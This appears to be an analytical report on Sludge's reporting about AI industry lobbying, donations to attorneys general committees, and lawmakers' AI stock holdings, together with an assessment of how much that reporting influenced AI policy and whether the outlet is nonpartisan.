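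The ITI Institute told the House that it wanted to show staff firsthand how American companies build and use technology, that it had paid for everything itself, and that the trip included no recreation. This is a reasonable case, because people who write rules for chip factories should probably visit one. But aides can also learn about AI from sponsors with less at stake in the bill. Stanford runs its boot camp, and a House filing includes an invitation to an MIT seminar on AI for senior congressional staff. Moore cited academics who told the Associated Press that presenting lobbying as education gives AI companies an edge over impartial groups.

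### The governors' meeting in Phoenix

AI companies have also sought out officials in the states, whose laws they want Congress to override. The leaked list for the Democratic Governors Association's December 2025 meeting included five people from Amazon, three from Microsoft, two each from Google, Meta and Waymo, and Chan Park from OpenAI. Meta's two included Mona Pasquil Rogers, its California policy director and a former adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom was also at the meeting.

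President Trump signed his order against state AI laws a few days later. Moore and Shaw contrasted the near silence of Democratic governors with the loud opposition of Republican ones, 17 of whom had written to congressional leaders in June to oppose preemption. The meeting with lobbyists in Phoenix can't have started the Democrats' silence, because Moore and Shaw reported that it had lasted through the month before the order. Newsom criticized the "corruption" of the order on the day Trump signed it.

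That same week, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed rewriting the RAISE Act to match California's weaker law. Her version removed a ban on releasing AI models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm." The proposal matters more than governors' public statements because it changed what a state would require of AI companies. To show that lobbying caused the change, a reporter would need records of what the companies asked Hochul for and when.

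### Gifts to attorneys general committees

State attorneys general enforce the new AI safety laws. California's can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and from January 2027 New York's can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations of the RAISE Act. Moore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, found that tech companies had given more than $2 million since the start of 2025 to the two national committees, one for each party, that help elect attorneys general. More than half of the money arrived in the few months before the July 2026 story.

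The table shows the main gifts, along with the cases and official actions that Moore described.

| Donor | To the Democratic committee | To the Republican committee | Cases and official actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $250,000 in June 2026 | $250,000 in the same quarter | 44 attorneys general wrote to Google and other AI firms in August 2025 about chatbots and children |
| Meta | $200,000 in April 2026 | $200,000 in the same quarter | Meta received the August 2025 letter; Texas opened an investigation of Meta AI Studio in 2025 |
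| Amazon | $125,000 in June 2026 | $125,000 in the same quarter | None named |
| OpenAI | $75,000 in April 2025 and $125,000 in March 2026 | $75,000 in May 2025 | California and Delaware approved its restructuring in October 2025; in June 2026 a group of states subpoenaed it and Florida sued it |
| xAI | $25,000 on May 4, 2026 | None reported | xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025; in January he announced an investigation of sexual deepfakes made with its Grok model |
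| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 on May 6, 2026 | None named |

Google, Meta and Amazon each gave equal amounts to both parties, which suggests they wanted good relations with whoever won. The xAI gift is the oddest, because Elon Musk's company gave to the Democratic committee while suing Rob Bonta of California, one of the party's most prominent attorneys general, and two months after a judge refused to block the law it was challenging. OpenAI's timing is also awkward, because its first gift to the Democratic committee came six months before Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings, another Democrat, approved its plan to become more of a for-profit company.

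But the dates don't show that any company got anything in return for its donations. OpenAI had given to both committees before New York's Democratic attorney general led the states' subpoena and Florida's Republican attorney general sued the company. Bonta and Jennings pressed OpenAI for changes before they approved its plan. Meta's and Amazon's gifts to the Democratic committee were similar to those of past years, so the new AI cases probably don't explain them. Google's gift is more suggestive, because it had made only two gifts of $25,000 to that committee in 2020. Anthropic gave to the Republican committee, although the officials then enforcing the California and New York safety laws were both Democrats.

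Moore's headline also omits the committees, which received the companies' money; the attorneys general themselves did not. Better evidence of influence would be a case that an attorney general dropped after a gift while other states with the same facts continued theirs, or messages in which a donor raised a case. The filings show a conflict of interest because both committees take money from companies that their members are investigating or suing. Neither committee answered Moore's questions about it.

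### Nvidia's access to Trump

Nvidia had 28 lobbyists listing AI in 2025, about half as many as Meta. Transformer's *Not everyone’s happy about Jensen Huang’s direct line to Trump* reported that the company's influence depended much more on chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with Trump. *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia’s CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (Moore, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he had promised Huang "really easy access to the president." Trump approved action three times in 2026 to stop the suspected rerouting of Nvidia chips to China, and Lutnick held it up each time. Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore at the center of the case, denies wrongdoing.

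The account of the delays came from Axios, and much of the rest of the story from CNBC and CNN. Moore also cited securities filings by Cantor Fitzgerald, the Wall Street firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The firm reported holding about 71 percent fewer Nvidia shares at the end of September than a year earlier. Cantor says it held the shares because of client transactions and did not profit from inside information.

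## Did the reporting affect the debate over AI rules?

Sludge's reporting affected the debate only a little, as far as anyone can show. A House Republican leader responded to one of its AI stories on television, and twelve advocacy groups quoted another in a letter to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Other outlets, most of them progressive, repeated some of the findings. But no bill, vote or resignation is known to have resulted from the coverage.

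### The letter to Jeffries

On December 9, 2025, Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, co-chaired by Representatives Valerie Foushee, Josh Gottheimer and Ted Lieu. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined them because they were the senior Democrats on two committees that handle AI. According to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Lofgren's office, the commission would develop its expertise "in partnership with the innovation community," among others.

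Sludge published its story on the five leaders the same day. It reported that they "rank among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to Big Tech and AI," citing their stocks, donations and bills. Gottheimer held up to tens of millions of dollars in tech stock. That July he had helped introduce a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules and with less risk of enforcement. Lofgren had received more money from the internet industry over her career than any other current House Democrat except one.

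The advocacy groups wrote to Jeffries on January 8, 2026, the day the co-chairs were due to hold their first meeting with him. The Revolving Door Project's *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026) quotes Sludge's line about "the deepest ties," cites the story in a footnote, and names Sludge as the source on Gottheimer's Microsoft stock. It asks Jeffries to appoint members with pro-consumer and pro-worker records. Twelve groups signed, although Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) counted eleven.

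The groups would probably have written to Jeffries anyway. The Revolving Door Project, which organized the letter, tracks corporate influence on the executive branch and had already made its own case against the commission. Three days after Sludge's story, the project's researcher Henry Burke criticized the appointments in The American Prospect (2025) without mentioning Sludge. He used some of the same evidence and added more. For example, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto mogul who later went to prison, spent almost $1 million to help Foushee in 2022. Only one of the letter's 18 footnotes links to Sludge. The groups' most direct evidence about preemption came from Politico, which had quoted Gottheimer saying that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs."

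Lieu defended the commission to Axios by saying it was trying to get a federal AI standard through Congress. He said he was asking the White House and the tech industry whether they wanted rules from 17 states or from Congress. Foushee said the commission would try to spread AI's benefits to all Americans, and she cited her record on antitrust and civil rights. In *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Josh Gottheimer's office had promised briefings from academics and civil society groups as well as companies. None of these statements answers the complaint about stocks and donations.

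The commission's later conduct is a better defense. Burke had written that it seemed "poised to legitimize" preemption, but in June 2026 its leaders refused to back the Obernolte-Trahan draft. They may have become more cautious because of the criticism, or because the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of lawmakers, had urged the commission in March to oppose preemption. Or the leaders may have thought the bill was weak, as they said at the time.

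Gottheimer was still a co-chair in October 2026, so Jeffries had not given the groups what they most wanted. A month earlier, Goldstein (2026) had reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that commission members received outsized financial support, but there is no sign that his investigation grew out of Sludge's. Jeffries was by then calling for "decisive congressional action immediately" on AI, in the same week that a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and another who still worked there warned that AI could escape human control. Those warnings explain his urgency much better than Sludge's nine-month-old story about his colleagues' stocks.

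### Lisa McClain's xAI stock

The clearest response to any of Sludge's AI stories came from Representative Lisa McClain of Michigan, who chairs the House Republican Conference. *GOP Leader's Family Buys xAI Stock Days Before Pentagon Integration* (Shaw, 2026) reported on January 14 that her husband had bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private stock in xAI on December 15, 2025. A week after the purchase, the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok models to its platform for unclassified work. On January 13, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would also have access to classified networks.

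The STOCK Act bars members of Congress and their immediate families from trading on nonpublic information they get through their positions. Shaw wrote that there was no public evidence McClain had received any. Her office didn't answer his questions, but the same day a NewsNation host asked her whether she could assure viewers that the purchase wasn't based on inside information. McClain said "100 percent." If it had been, she said, "we wouldn't have bought 100,000 shares," and the family would have bought "a heck of a lot more." She probably meant $100,000, which is roughly the bottom of the range in her filing. The Independent's *MAGA lawmaker says of course she didn’t insider trade* credited Sludge with the story, as did The Daily Beast.

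Her answer was poor, because a small trade on inside information is still illegal. She also said that the Pentagon doesn't release such information, but trading on information is insider trading only if it hasn't been released. She could have made better arguments. xAI had held a Pentagon contract since July 2025, so any investor could have guessed that more military work was coming. Finviz also reported that the purchase was part of xAI's latest funding round, so the company may have determined the timing.

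The publicity doesn't seem to have deterred the family from buying AI stocks. *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (Moore and Shaw, 2026) reported that McClain's husband had bought up to $515,000 of stock in four AI companies since December 2025, including the xAI purchase. House Republicans were already advancing a bill to limit lawmakers' future stock purchases when Shaw's story came out. As of October, no law stopped members from owning shares in companies they oversee.

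### Do lawmakers' AI stocks explain their positions?

Sludge later counted AI investments across Congress. In *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry*, Moore (2026) found that at least 105 members, or about one in five, reported household investments in AI developers, chipmakers, data center companies and similar firms. The total was between $75 million and $287 million. By October, when Moore and Shaw wrote up the analysis for *The Nation*, the count had risen to 106 members and the total to between $82.8 million and $325 million.

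About half of that money belongs to two households. Nancy Pelosi's husband, Paul, held between $28.4 million and $134.9 million, and Gottheimer's household held between $8.5 million and $38 million. Most of the money across Congress is in large companies such as Nvidia, Meta and Alphabet, which many investors would own regardless of their views on AI policy. The holdings can still create a conflict of interest, but the "one in five" figure covers very different cases. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, is on the list because her husband owns a tenth of a small drone-related AI company, a stake she valued at $1,000 or less.

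Moore also found that at least 44 of the investors sit on committees that handle AI safety, chips, consumer protection or trade with China. But Moore and Shaw report that around one in five members of the key committees owns AI shares, the same proportion as in Congress as a whole, so there is no sign that AI investors have gathered on those committees.

Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026) reported on the analysis the same day and suggested that the findings might help explain why Congress had not regulated AI. Moore and Shaw ended their article with a similar warning that lawmakers could base decisions about AI on their personal investments.

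A few weeks earlier, Pirate Wires (2026), a publication sympathetic to the tech industry, had used the same kind of filings to make nearly the opposite accusation. It identified ten members with AI or data center investments who had sponsored bills to slow data center construction or publicly criticized data centers, and it questioned whether their doubts were sincere. One was Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who proposed a tax on data centers' gross receipts. His wife held more than $1 million in each of Nvidia and Alphabet, and she and two of their children had between $103,000 and $246,000 in a fund that invests in data centers.

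If owning the stock makes a lawmaker suspect both for helping the industry and for opposing it, we can't learn much from the ownership. The ten examples show that a portfolio is a poor guide to a lawmaker's position, though they can't show that investments never affect votes. Wyden, for instance, might have proposed a higher tax if his family had owned nothing. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against a ban on state AI laws also shows that portfolios are a poor guide, since at most one senator with AI stock can have sided with the companies that wanted the ban. *Lawmakers Hold Stocks in Defense, Energy, and Tech Companies They Oversee* (Moore, 2025) reported that Luna herself has led an effort to force a House vote on banning lawmakers from owning stocks.

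A real test would compare how investors and non-investors from the same party voted on a close AI bill, but Congress hasn't held many close votes on AI bills.

### A clearer case from 2018

An older story had a much more obvious result. On July 12, 2018, Alex Kotch reported that Representative Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, owned stock in the private prison company CoreCivic. She sold it four days later, according to the disclosure filing cited in *Florida Rep Sells Stock in Private Prison Company After Report Reveals Investments* (Kotch, 2018). Frankel said that her financial adviser had bought the $6,827 of shares without her involvement and that she told the adviser to sell as soon as she was "alerted to the purchase."

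Sludge deserves only part of the credit for the sale. Kotch was one of its reporters, but his July story ran on The Young Turks, a progressive news network, and Sludge published the follow-up in September. *Impacts of Sludge's Reporting (So Far)* (Moore, 2018) still lists the sale among Sludge's results.

Sludge's reporting more plausibly affected policy in one case on Moore's list. Carlos Menchaca, a New York City councilmember, told Moore that a constituent had forwarded a Sludge story about contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and asked, "What are you doing about this?" The council later passed a resolution urging Congress to abolish ICE. A bill to cancel the city's contracts with the agency was still in committee when Moore wrote.

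Nobody has given a comparable account of how a Sludge story changed an AI bill, partly because AI law is harder to change. Frankel could get rid of her shares with one instruction to her adviser, while a federal AI law needs majorities in both chambers. Dozens of companies, unions and advocacy groups are also trying to influence that law, so it would be hard to tell if a Sludge story did change a lawmaker's mind.

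### Which findings were Sludge's own?

Sludge's most original AI reporting covers officials' contacts with the industry. It obtained the list of lobbyists at the Democratic governors' meeting, and it pieced together the staff trips and the gifts to attorneys general committees from filings that few reporters read. No lawmaker or campaign is known to have acted on any of these stories. The stories about McClain and the commission's leaders spread more widely, perhaps because each was about specific politicians with embarrassing investments, which is easy to explain.

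Other Sludge stories rely heavily on someone else's work, such as the Wall Street Journal's scoop on Leading the Future's launch, Axios' account of the Nvidia delays and Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists. Sludge (2026) also repeated and credited Public Citizen's finding that the number of lobbyists citing data centers rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. Repeating such findings usefully brings them to new readers, but it makes Sludge's influence even harder to trace. A Common Dreams opinion piece in the summer of 2026 credited the one-in-four figure for AI lobbyists to "a watchdog analysis," and its writer could easily have found the number without reading Sludge.

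At least one detail also went wrong as the story spread. The Nation (2025) joined the criticism of Jeffries's commission that December, crediting The American Prospect's David Dayen. It called Gottheimer, who represents New Jersey, a New York representative, and put his Microsoft stock at more than $40 million. Moore and Shaw later valued his household's whole AI portfolio at no more than $38 million, though he may have sold some stock in between. Common Dreams' *Hakeem Jeffries Pilloried for Putting Pro-Industry Democrats on AI Policy Task Force* (2025) handled the story better, quoting Sludge by name and adding its own figures, including the $265,000 Lofgren had received from Google over her career.

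### Is Sludge nonpartisan?

Sludge calls itself nonpartisan, and its choice of targets supports that. Of its ten most recent AI stories in late 2026, five were about Democrats alone, one was about the Trump administration, and four were about both parties or the industry. One of the five, *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026), reported that Helen Milby, the New Democrats' fundraiser, also advises the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress.

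This record doesn't fit InfluenceWatch's complaint that Sludge mainly goes after opponents of left-of-center policies. The complaint dates from around 2019, before the AI coverage began, and was only partly right even then. InfluenceWatch itself described a 2018 Sludge story about $430,000 that Beto O'Rourke, a Texas Democrat, had taken from oil and gas executives. After the story came out, an environmental group removed him from its list of politicians who had pledged to refuse fossil fuel money.

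Sludge has a political outlook. It usually criticizes Democrats from the left, for being too close to business. The outside experts in its AI stories tend to come from groups that want stricter rules, such as Public Citizen. It has published jointly with The Young Turks and *The Nation*. In 2018 it presented the resolution to abolish ICE as one of its achievements, which a newsroom with no position on immigration probably wouldn't have done.

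None of this makes the filings less accurate, and readers can check most of them. But it probably affects which stories Sludge pursues and who acts on them. Progressive groups read Sludge and have some influence over Jeffries, so a story about his appointments was useful to them. They have much less influence over Republican leaders, who controlled the House throughout this period.
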